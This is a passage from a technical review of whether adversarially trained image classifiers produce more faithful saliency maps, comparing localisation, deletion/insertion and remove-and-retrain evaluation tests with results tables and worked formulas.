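For one-layer models the reply is correct, because a feature with zero weight has no influence. Chalasani and colleagues found that several features of the mushroom data significantly affected the standard model but had essentially no effect on the adversarially trained one. The e-mail data gave a similar result. Image networks also provide some support. Gong and colleagues trained networks on artificial pictures in which they knew which region distinguished the classes. With $L_\infty$ training, the map marked 65% of that region, up from 44%, and 31% of the marked pixels lay inside it, up from 16%. But this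 test compares the map with what is informative in the data, and a network might still rely on something else.

For photographs, it is unclear whether sparser gradient maps mean that adversarially trained networks use fewer pixels. A gradient describes the response to tiny changes, which adversarial training is designed to flatten. A network's output could stay the same when a pixel changes within the training budget but shift substantially when it changes by more, so the gradient map could be sparse even though the network uses many pixels. This problem affects Integrated Gradients less, because its path runs from a black picture to the image. The sparsity gains that Chalasani and colleagues report for Integrated Gradients are therefore better evidence than gains on plain gradients that these networks use fewer pixels.

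A direct test would change features by large amounts and count how many the network depends on. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) defines such a count, called effective complexity. As Subhash and colleagues summarise it, this is the smallest number of top-scored features that must be kept at their actual values, while the others vary, for the expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. If the count is much lower for a robust network than for a standard one of similar accuracy, the robust network's map is sparse because the network depends on fewer pixels. If the counts are about the same, adversarial training has changed the gradients near the image without much changing how the network depends on its input.

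## Do adversarially trained networks score better on localisation, deletion and insertion?

Unlike sparsity scores, which use only the saliency map, localisation tests compare the map with the object's position in the picture, and deletion and insertion tests compare it with how the network responds when pixels are removed or restored. In the main study to apply all these tests to both standard and robust networks, the robust networks scored better on localisation when the maps came from gradients, but generally not when they came from other methods. Robust networks also scored better in every deletion comparison and worse in every insertion comparison, largely because their predictions are less confident.

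### Comparing the map with the object

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the simplest localisation test, the Pointing Game. The experimenter computes a map for a class of object in the picture and finds the pixel with the highest score. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies on an object of that class, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object because the coarsest maps they tested were seven cells across. The test does not measure whether the network classifies the picture correctly.

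Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs but only 27.7% on COCO, where the scenes are more crowded. These scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large and central the objects are.

Because the result depends on a single pixel, noise in the map can cause a miss. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that averaging the plain-gradient maps of a ResNet-50 onto a 16 by 16 grid raised the hit rate from 55.6% to 63.0%. A robust network may beat a standard one partly because its gradients are smoother. LIME maps also contain ties, since all pixels of a patch share one score, and the software library Quantus counts a hit if any of the top-scoring pixels touches the object. Picking one of those pixels at random removed most of LIME's advantage.

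Weakly supervised localisation requires the map to cover the whole object. The supervision is "weak" because the network learned only from class labels, never from boxes. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They keep the pixels at or above a threshold $\tau$ and draw the tightest box around the largest connected group. They then divide the area that this box shares with the human-drawn box $B$ by the area that the two boxes cover together, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). A ratio of at least 0.5 counts as correct, so over $N$ images with maps $s^{(n)}$ the accuracy is

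$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),\,B^{(n)}\big) \ge 0.5\Big]$$

The final score is the accuracy at the best threshold. A predicted box inside the true one, with 70% of its width and height, has a ratio of 0.49 and fails.

A change that improves an attribution method's score in the Pointing Game can worsen its score in box localisation. Zhang and colleagues modified their attribution method to highlight the most distinctive part of an object. With GoogLeNet, this raised Pointing Game accuracy on PASCAL VOC from 79.3% to 85.1%, but also raised the box localisation error rate on ImageNet from 38.7% to 57.0%.

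Both tests assume that the network's evidence lies on the object. Choe and colleagues prove that localisation can fail even with perfect knowledge of which patches indicate which class. If water predicts the label "duck" better than a duck's feet do, every threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. A faithful map can therefore score badly, as in the example of the car and the road. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) rejects object masks as a standard for explanations for this reason. When networks are compared, better localisation can mean that the maps are more accurate or that the network relies less on the background. Relying less on the background would be an advantage of the network, but not of its explanations.

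One advantage of localisation scores for comparing networks is that they don't depend on the size of a network's gradients. Multiplying a map by a positive constant changes neither which pixel is highest nor the rescaled map.

### Comparing the map with the network's response

Deletion and insertion don't need human annotation. Let $x_{-t}$ be the image after removal of the fraction $t$ of pixels with the highest scores, and let $x_{+t}$ be an empty or blurred image in which only those pixels have been restored. With $p_c$ as the probability of the class, the scores are

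$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{-t})\,dt, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{+t})\,dt$$

The experimenter removes or restores a fixed number of pixels at a time and records the probability after each step. A good map should give a small area under the probability curve for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Deletion and insertion scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because the network might mistake an oval group of restored pixels on a plain background for a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 images and found that changing the replacement value affected which methods scored best on deletion.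 *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that scores depend on how many pixels each step removes and on whether the experimenter tracks the predicted or the true class.

The deletion and insertion tests also rest on the assumptions that pixels contribute independently and that an image with missing pixels still resembles a real one. A grey or black pixel can itself carry meaning, for example by showing the darkness around a lit match.

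### Twelve networks and nine attribution methods

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues applied all four tests to 12 ImageNet networks. Five were standard networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2), and five were robust networks with the same architectures. The other two were ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which uses both unaltered and attacked images.

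The nine attribution methods fall into three groups:

- **Gradient-based:** plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.
- **Activation-based:** Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, which takes its weights for the feature maps from the network's last layer. CAM does not work on AlexNet or MobileNet.
- **Perturbation-based:** RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small blurred mask that lowers the class probability. Extremal Perturbation does a similar search for masks of several fixed sizes.

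For each architecture, Nourelahi and colleagues used 2,000 images that both the standard and the robust network classified correctly, so the robust network's lower accuracy does not distort the comparison and the predicted class is always the true one. They excluded images with more than one marked object or with an object that filled over half the frame, because a blob at the centre of such images would score well on localisation. Deletion and insertion ran in steps of 448 pixels, or 112 steps for a 224 by 224 image.

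The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the standard network's score before the slash and the robust network's after it.

| Method | Pointing Game (%) | Box localisation (%) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 64.50 / 86.15 | 36.45 / 54.05 | 0.125 / 0.078 | 0.585 / 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.30 / 86.65 | 40.55 / 51.35 | 0.086 / 0.045 | 0.630 / 0.530 |
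| SHAP | 74.05 / 87.35 | 36.25 / 52.15 | 0.077 / 0.039 | 0.631 / 0.536 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.95 / 91.95 | 66.10 / 67.15 | 0.115 / 0.056 | 0.800 / 0.466 |
| CAM | 92.00 / 91.95 | 65.80 / 67.10 | 0.115 / 0.056 | 0.799 / 0.466 |
| RISE | 93.20 / 92.05 | 52.60 / 65.75 | 0.108 / 0.050 | 0.819 / 0.469 |
| LIME | 81.05 / 78.80 | 45.50 / 46.95 | 0.108 / 0.042 | 0.803 / 0.471 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.70 / 63.95 | 33.45 / 30.85 | 0.125 / 0.087 | 0.738 / 0.517 |
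| Extremal Perturbation | 91.25 / 90.15 | 58.00 / 57.90 | 0.122 / 0.057 | 0.809 / 0.481 |

Nourelahi and colleagues found that, across architectures, robust networks localised significantly better than standard ones with gradient-based methods ($p < 0.003$), but found no significant difference with the other two groups of methods. With plain gradients, the robust network scored higher in all five pairs on both localisation tests. Its gain in the Pointing Game was about 20 percentage points or more for ResNet-50 and DenseNet, but only 3 to 4 points for AlexNet and MobileNet. With Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the robust AlexNet scored slightly lower than the standard one in the Pointing Game and about 7 points lower on box localisation.

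Even after the gain, the robust ResNet-50's gradient maps localised objects less well than the standard network's Grad-CAM maps. Someone who only wants accurate localisation would do better to change the attribution method than to retrain the network.

RISE is an exception to the overall pattern, as the robust network did better in box localisation in all five pairs, by 4 to 18 points. The settings may explain this, because Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the perturbation-based methods separately for each network. For RISE, this gave mask grids of 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 cells for the robust networks, and 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 for the standard ones. Coarser masks give broader maps, which can fill more of the box without moving the highest point. This explanation fits the Pointing Game scores for RISE, which hardly differed between the networks.

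The standard network scored higher than the robust one in the Pointing Game in all 15 comparisons using LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation, usually by a few points. The gap was wider on 2,000 random images, some of which the networks misclassified. With RISE, the robust ResNet-50 trailed by about 7.6 points on these images, compared with 1.2 points on images that both networks classified correctly. Classification errors can therefore cause some of the apparent difference between explanations.

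### Why robust networks win on deletion and lose on insertion

In all 43 pairings of an architecture with an explanation method that works on it, the robust network scored better on deletion and worse on insertion. If both tests measured the quality of explanations, their results should not conflict so consistently.

On the selected images, the standard ResNet-50 had a mean confidence of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56. Suppose that the two networks respond to the removal of pixels in exactly the same way relative to their starting confidence $p_0$. The deletion curve is then $p_0\,r(t)$ for both, with the same function $r$, and its area is $p_0\int_0^1 r(t)\,dt$. The same applies to the insertion curve, which ends at $p_0$. If the relative areas are 0.10 for deletion and 0.80 for insertion, the scores are:

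| | Standard ($p_0 = 0.89$) | Robust ($p_0 = 0.56$) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.089 | 0.056 | Robust |
| Insertion | 0.712 | 0.448 | Standard |

The maps are equally good by construction, but the robust network scores better on deletion and worse on insertion. These invented scores are close to those measured for RISE and Grad-CAM.

Across ten standard and robust networks, Nourelahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a network's mean confidence and its mean deletion score. For individual images, the correlation was 0.78. Half of the networks are robust, and these are all less confident than the standard ones, so we can't tell from the first correlation alone whether deletion scores are related to confidence or to robustness. The five standard networks are a better test because none of them had adversarial training. Their mean confidences are 0.78 for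 GoogLeNet, 0.79 for AlexNet, 0.87 for MobileNet, 0.89 for ResNet-50 and 0.90 for DenseNet, and their mean deletion scores rise in the same order, from 0.073 to 0.135.

The Pointing Game and box localisation largely agree, with a correlation of 0.82, but their correlations with deletion and insertion lie between −0.10 and 0.18. Deletion and insertion scores have a correlation of 0.86, but since a high score is bad on deletion and good on insertion, the two tests tend to disagree. In one example, a picture of a pay phone, the CAM maps of the standard and robust GoogLeNet look alike, but the robust network's map scores better on deletion and the standard network's scores better on insertion.

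According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharply concentrated maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. Robust networks have sparser gradient maps, so map shape could widen the gap for gradient-based methods. This is a less likely explanation for CAM and Grad-CAM, where the two networks' maps look similar for most images.

Confidence does not explain all the differences either. Dividing the ResNet-50 scores by mean confidence is a crude way to correct for it. With plain gradients, this makes the deletion scores equal, at 0.14, and reverses the insertion result, to 0.66 for the standard network and 0.89 for the robust one. With Grad-CAM, the robust network still does better on deletion (0.10 against 0.13) and worse on insertion (0.83 against 0.90). Perhaps it loses confidence faster whichever part of an image is missing. Removing pixels in random order would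 test this.

Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using deletion and insertion to compare networks with different distributions of confidence.

### AdvProp networks, which are confident and resist attacks

The AdvProp networks help separate the effect of robustness on deletion scores from that of confidence. They withstood the study's attacks on 69% and 74% of images, compared with 36% for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.35% for the standard one, but their mean confidence was about 0.9, like the standard network's. Their deletion scores averaged 0.112 and 0.121, slightly worse than the standard network's 0.108 and much worse than the robust network's 0.057. This suggests that robustness itself does not improve deletion scores.

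AdvProp also makes it possible to compare gradient maps between networks with nearly equal confidence and accuracy. The table shows the version trained with one-step attacks, with all four explanation scores for plain gradients.

| | Standard | AdvProp | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 76.15 | 77.31 | 56.25 |
| Pointing Game (%) | 64.50 | 75.60 | 86.15 |
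| Box localisation (%) | 36.45 | 48.90 | 54.05 |
| Deletion | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.078 |
| Insertion | 0.585 | 0.699 | 0.500 |

The AdvProp network beats the standard one on all four tests, and does so with Integrated Gradients too. This is the study's best evidence that training on attacked images improves gradient maps, since confidence and accuracy can explain little of the difference. With Grad-CAM, however, the AdvProp network localises objects less well than the standard one.

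The network trained against five-step attacks scored 58.80% in the Pointing Game with Grad-CAM but 91.10% with CAM, although the two methods give almost identical results on most of the other networks. The low Grad-CAM score brings its average over eight methods down to 78.5%, below the standard network's 80.1%. If Grad-CAM had matched CAM, the average would have been 82.6%.

### Adding the map to the image instead of removing pixels

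Confidence still affects the result when accuracy is measured instead of probability. *Smaller is Better* (2025) compared networks for use in vehicles by removing the features with the highest plain-gradient scores. Accuracy fell faster for the adversarially trained network than for networks with ordinary training or pruning, which removes some of a network's connections. The paper treats a faster fall as a sign of more faithful maps, but low-confidence predictions are also easier to overturn. At a confidence of 0.56, the leading class's logit may be only 0.24 higher than the next, while at 0.89 it is at least 2.09 higher.

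Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, propose a test that removes no pixels. It adds a scaled copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image, over and over:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon\,a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

After each step the network classifies the altered images. The faster its accuracy falls, the more faithful the map is supposed to be, because the pixels with the highest scores change the most. As a baseline, Nielsen and colleagues add random Gaussian noise in place of the map. They divide the accuracy with the map by the accuracy with noise and take the area under the curve of this ratio, so a smaller area is better.

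The study tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and on three sets of medical images (colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells). The networks were a ResNet18 with standard training, a ResNet18 trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and a Bayesian network, which carries a mean and a covariance through its layers instead of single values. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 84%, 70% and 68%, respectively. None of them had adversarial training, so the results give little direct evidence about adversarially trained networks.

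Of the six attribution methods, only plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, consistently did better than random noise. The robust networks scored better than the standard one with some methods but not others, and no network scored best across all methods and datasets. Nielsen and colleagues therefore concluded that robust networks are not in general more explainable, even though their maps look more plausible. The exception was the Bayesian network, which did best with plain gradients.

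EvalAttAI avoids one part of the confidence problem. Both accuracy curves start from the unaltered images, so their ratio starts at 1 for every network. However, the formula adds the map at its original size, and that size depends on the network. Take a linear network whose correct class leads by a logit difference $m$, with gradient $w$. Let the map point in the direction that reduces the lead, $a = -w$. Each step then lowers the lead by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2^2$, and the prediction changes after

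$$s = \frac{m}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2^2}$$

steps. Doubling all logits doubles $m$ and $w$, which halves $s$. The score improves, although the predictions stay the same. A penalty that makes gradients 30 times smaller, as the Jacobian penalty did on handwritten digits, would make each step about 900 times less effective.

If the map is instead the gradient of the probability, its size depends directly on confidence. With two classes, this gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the lead. The factor is 0.10 at a confidence of 0.89 and 0.25 at 0.56, so the less confident network's map is 2.5 times as large for the same $w$. Rescaling all maps to a common length would make the step size equal, but a less confident network would still start with a smaller lead, which a smaller change could remove.

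The baseline is also biased, because a network trained on noisy images keeps more of its accuracy when the experimenter adds noise. If adding the map reduces accuracy to 40% in both networks, while noise reduces it to 60% in the standard network and 80% in the noise-trained one, the ratios are 0.67 and 0.50, and the noise-trained network appears to have the more faithful map.

The success of plain gradients is also less informative than it seems, because a test that adds the map to the image favours gradient maps. For a small change of fixed length, moving along the gradient changes a network's output fastest. The effect on accuracy also depends on the map's sign. Adding the gradient of the correct class's score would raise that score, so accuracy should fall only if the map points the other way, as the gradient of the loss does.

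### Do perturbation tests suit adversarially trained networks?

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks to classify photographs of skin lesions and found that adversarial training made the gradient maps sharper and more focused on the lesion. They chose to judge this by eye rather than use the available metrics, because those rely on perturbing the input, which they thought would "make less sense for adversarially trained models".

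They do not develop the argument, but its strength depends on the size of the perturbation. EvalAttAI changes images in small steps, often along the gradient, which is close to what adversarial training trains a network to resist. A test proposed by Nieradzik and colleagues has the same problem. To keep images close to the training data, they apply a weak adversarial attack to the whole picture and then undo it pixel by pixel, starting with the pixels that the map scores highest. If the map is good, the class probability should recover quickly. This may work well for ranking attribution methods on a standard network, but on a robust network the attack may barely lower the probability, so even a poor map could get a high score.

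Deletion makes much larger changes than the attacks in the study by Nourelahi and colleagues, which had an $L_2$ budget of 3. If greying out a pixel moves each of its three colour values by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first step of 448 pixels produces an $L_2$ change of about 11. A network that resists small attacks may still be sensitive to a change of that size. The robust ResNet-50 was, since its deletion scores were low with every attribution method, and with most methods they were low even in proportion to its confidence.

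Deletion still has a problem because neither network was trained on images with parts greyed out, and the two may react to them differently. The networks could be retrained on such images, but Nielsen and colleagues object that the test would then examine a different network from the one that produced the map.

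## Does retraining on the highlighted pixels give a fairer test?

The deletion test makes a network classify images unlike any in its training data, and the test's scores depend on the network's confidence. Training a new network on the altered images largely removes both problems. Under retraining, the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks still do better than those of standard networks, often by a wide margin. However, a retraining test measures how much the highlighted pixels reveal about the label, and the original network may have relied on other pixels.

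### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how a network trained on intact images reacts to missing pixels. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so lost information explains only about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the first network lost.

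Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses the original network to compute a map for every training and test image. In each image, the experimenter replaces a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels with the average colour. The experimenter then trains a new network of the same architecture on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues repeated this for shares from 10% to 90%, training five new networks for each share. The more the accuracy falls, the better the map. A companion test, KAR (keep and retrain), replaces the lowest-scored pixels instead, so a good map should keep accuracy high.

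One check of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, even though the first features removed were uninformative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

On three large image datasets, removing the pixels that plain gradients or Integrated Gradients scored highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. All these maps came from standard networks.

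ROAR is useful for comparing networks because it uses only each map's ranking of the pixels. The original network's confidence and the size of its gradients do not directly affect the score.

### What the mask gives away

The pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object, but the retrained network can still infer the class from where pixels are missing. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the map scores badly even though it is correct.

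They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any image content. With masks from one method, its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask, $x'$ the altered image and $I$ the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

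The term $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure, and $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask. If the holes are plainly visible, $I(C;M\mid x')$ is zero and the mask's information counts in full. If the holes are hard to detect, $I(C;M)$ and $I(C;M\mid x')$ nearly cancel.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the holes by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and a little noise. The filled images are close enough to ordinary ones that retraining makes little difference. When the highest-scored pixels were removed first, the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when the holes were filled with a constant colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which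 cuts computing time by about 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this filling method relies on properties of images and does not carry over to other data.

Nielsen and colleagues' objection to retraining does not apply to ROAD, because ROAD keeps the original network. But differences in confidence can again distort comparisons between networks.

The shape of the mask also biases both tests. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a dataset of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with rectangles, although neither mask used any information about a network. Blurring existing saliency maps with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring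 a finished map cannot add information about the network, so the improvement must come from the shape of the mask.

Adversarial training can make gradients smoother, so a robust network's map might score better on ROAR simply because its highest-scored pixels lie close together. Blurring the standard network's maps until they are equally smooth would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Keeping the best pixels or the worst

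Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare the top of a map's ranking with the bottom. For an attribution method $\mathcal{A}$, a network architecture $M$ and a share $k$ of the pixels, they define

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal{A},k) = \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{top}}) - \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{bot}})$$

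$\mathrm{PredPower}$ is the best accuracy a network of this architecture can reach with only the selected pixels as input and the rest set to zero. Shah and colleagues estimate it by training new networks and averaging the results over five runs. If the top 10% of pixels give an accuracy of 70% and the bottom 10% give 50%, the score is the difference, 20 points. A random order scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients are less informative than those with the smallest.

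The subtraction should also reduce the bias towards smooth maps. In a random but blurry map, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels are equally clumped, so the expected score is zero. A blurry map that always ranks the centre highest would still score well on pictures with centred objects.

The study ranked pixels by the size of the logit's gradient in standard and adversarially trained networks. ImageNet-10 contains 80,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

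| Dataset | Network | Score after standard training | Score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, and roughly 10 to 30 points higher at $k$ = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | About the same as a random order | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |

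Raising the perturbation budget increased the score at every $k$ on all four datasets. Robust networks also scored higher in three other architectures. At $k$ = 20%, the standard versions of DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while the versions given $L_\infty$ adversarial training with a budget of 6/255 scored about 15. Changing the learning rate of the retrained networks or filling the removed pixels with noise did not change the pattern. Without retraining, the results depended on the architecture. Standard ResNets still did badly, but the standard networks with two hidden layers did well.

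Gong and colleagues, by contrast, found that DiffROAR rose at a small budget but fell as the budget increased. The two results may be compatible, because the fall had begun by 0.05, about twice the 6/255 that Shah and colleagues used for these three architectures.

### Does a larger budget always help?

Before DiffROAR, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, applied ROAR and KAR to small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They trained the networks against $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, increasing the attack budget in small steps, and ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss. They scored ROAR by the area above the curve of retrained accuracy and KAR by the area below the corresponding curve, in each case subtracting the same area for a random pixel order.

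Both scores rose with the budget, except the KAR score for plain gradients from $L_2$-trained networks. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave better scores than the gradient alone. But accuracy on unaltered images fell almost steadily as the scores rose.

For the same loss of accuracy, $L_2$ training gave better ROAR scores and $L_\infty$ training gave better KAR scores. Kim and colleagues infer that $L_2$ training is better at emphasising important pixels and $L_\infty$ training at identifying unimportant ones. The bias towards smooth maps could also explain these results, since Kim and colleagues describe the $L_2$ gradients as smooth and the $L_\infty$ gradients as sparse and discontinuous.

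Kim and colleagues also propose a reason why robust networks' maps look better. They trained a generative model on each of three datasets and used it to measure how far an attacked image lies from the set of realistic images. Attacks on robust networks produced more realistic images than attacks on standard networks, and the difference was greater at larger attack budgets. They suggest that a standard network's decision boundary tilts towards directions in which real images hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. They illustrated this with two-dimensional data, but Shah and colleagues object, citing earlier theoretical work, that this explanation does not hold beyond two dimensions.

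Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021) later used ROAR on ResNet-18 networks in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment* and found no clear benefit from larger budgets. With 80% of the pixels removed, $L_2$ budgets from 1 to 2.5 gave retrained accuracies between 63.7% and 66.4% on CIFAR-10. The largest $L_\infty$ budget, 16/255, gave the worst maps, with accuracies of about 71%, compared with 65% to 68% for the smaller ones. Their smallest $L_2$ budget was already large, so most of the improvement may have occurred at smaller budgets.

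Zeng and colleagues also compared adversarial training with two other defences. The method they call Jacobian regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss, like that of Ross and Doshi-Velez, and it improved the ROAR score almost as much as adversarial training did. Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened output probabilities, which makes the trained network's gradients small. It scored about the same as standard training, so small gradients alone do not seem to be enough to improve the ranking of pixels.

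The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks on CIFAR-10 after different shares of pixels are removed. Lower is better. Occlusion scores each region by covering it and recording the change in the output.

| Source of the map | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 92.00 | 89.27 | 87.68 | 82.17 |
| Standard network, plain gradients | 91.08 | 88.86 | 86.34 | 80.04 |
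| Standard network, SmoothGrad | 90.20 | 86.37 | 80.18 | 69.91 |
| Robust network | 88.40 | 81.45 | 74.50 | 63.74 |
| Standard network, occlusion | 85.96 | 79.31 | 71.04 | 57.71 |

It is unclear which standard-network row to compare with the robust network. The main paper calls the robust maps SmoothGrad maps, but the supplement reports the same scores for what it calls plain gradients. At 80% removal, the robust network's advantage is 16 points if its maps are plain gradients and 6 points if they are SmoothGrad maps. Occlusion maps of the standard network did better than the robust network's maps.

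### Informative pixels and the pixels a network used

Zeng and colleagues then used the robust network's maps to explain the standard network. They conclude from the ROAR scores that these maps are more faithful to the standard network than its own gradients are. But ROAR doesn't use the original network once the masks are made, and both networks are ResNet-18s, so a map gets the same score whichever network it is supposed to explain. The result is better evidence against ROAR as a measure of faithfulness than for using one network's gradients to explain another.

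The main objection to retraining tests, made in *GANMEX* (2020), is that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas deletion without retraining measures how well it finds the features a particular network uses. Suppose pixels A and B each reveal the label completely, and a network uses only A. A faithful map ranks A first. But when A is removed, the retrained network learns to use B and its accuracy stays the same, so the faithful map looks worthless.

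Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. They reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been redundant, and removing a larger share should eventually reveal the redundancy. They make an exception for models that explicitly select features, for example through an $L_1$ penalty. For these models, the experimenter should first mask the inputs the original model ignores, so that the retrained one cannot use them.

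That exception could matter for robust networks, because $L_\infty$ adversarial training acts much like an $L_1$ penalty on the gradient. But in a deep network, nobody knows in advance which pixels to mask.

Shah and colleagues say the major limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR is the same assumption, that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks of the same architecture learn similar features in different training runs. That evidence is less reassuring when the original network was adversarially trained and the new one was not, since the two may rely on different features, as the models of the mushroom data did.

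### A dataset in which the useful pixels are known

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST to test their conclusions without retraining. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square crossed by lines, which is unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the predictions must depend on the digit, and a faithful map should mark the digit's block. The gradients of robust networks did so, but those of standard networks marked both blocks.

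Shah and colleagues call the cause feature leakage, meaning that the map for one picture also highlights places where useful features occur in other pictures. As a control, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients then marked only the digit. These networks had not learned to recognise digits lower down, and their accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom.

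They also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified setting. An input has $d$ blocks, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$:

$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\; \ldots,\; y u^* + \eta g_j,\; \ldots,\; \eta g_d\,]$$

The vector $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1, each $g_i$ is random noise, and $\eta$ is the size of the noise. The signal $yu^*$ appears in one block $j$, chosen at random from the first half of the blocks, so the second half never contains a signal.

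The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. If gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which separates the classes by the widest margin possible for a given size of weights. Shah and colleagues show that when $\eta < 1/(10d)$, some max-margin classifier has a loss gradient that is the same non-zero length in every block of the first half and zero in the second half. The gradient is correctly zero in the blocks that never matter, but it does not show which block contains the signal in a given input.

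A case with ten single-number blocks and no noise makes the mechanism easier to see. Each input has a single non-zero value, $+1$ or $-1$, somewhere in the first five positions. The function $f(x) = x_1 + \ldots + x_5$ classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 in all five positions, wherever the signal is. Now let an attacker change each value by up to 0.35. Together, the five changes can shift the sum by 1.75, which is enough to reverse the sign. A function that ignores small values resists the attack:

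$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.35)\big]$$

The attacker can reduce a signal of 1 to 0.65. The signal then still contributes 0.30, while the other four positions contribute nothing. On an unaltered input, the gradient of $h$ is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else. When Shah and colleagues trained wide networks on this data, the standard network gave equal weight to all five positions, while the network trained against attacks of size 0.35 highlighted only the signal.

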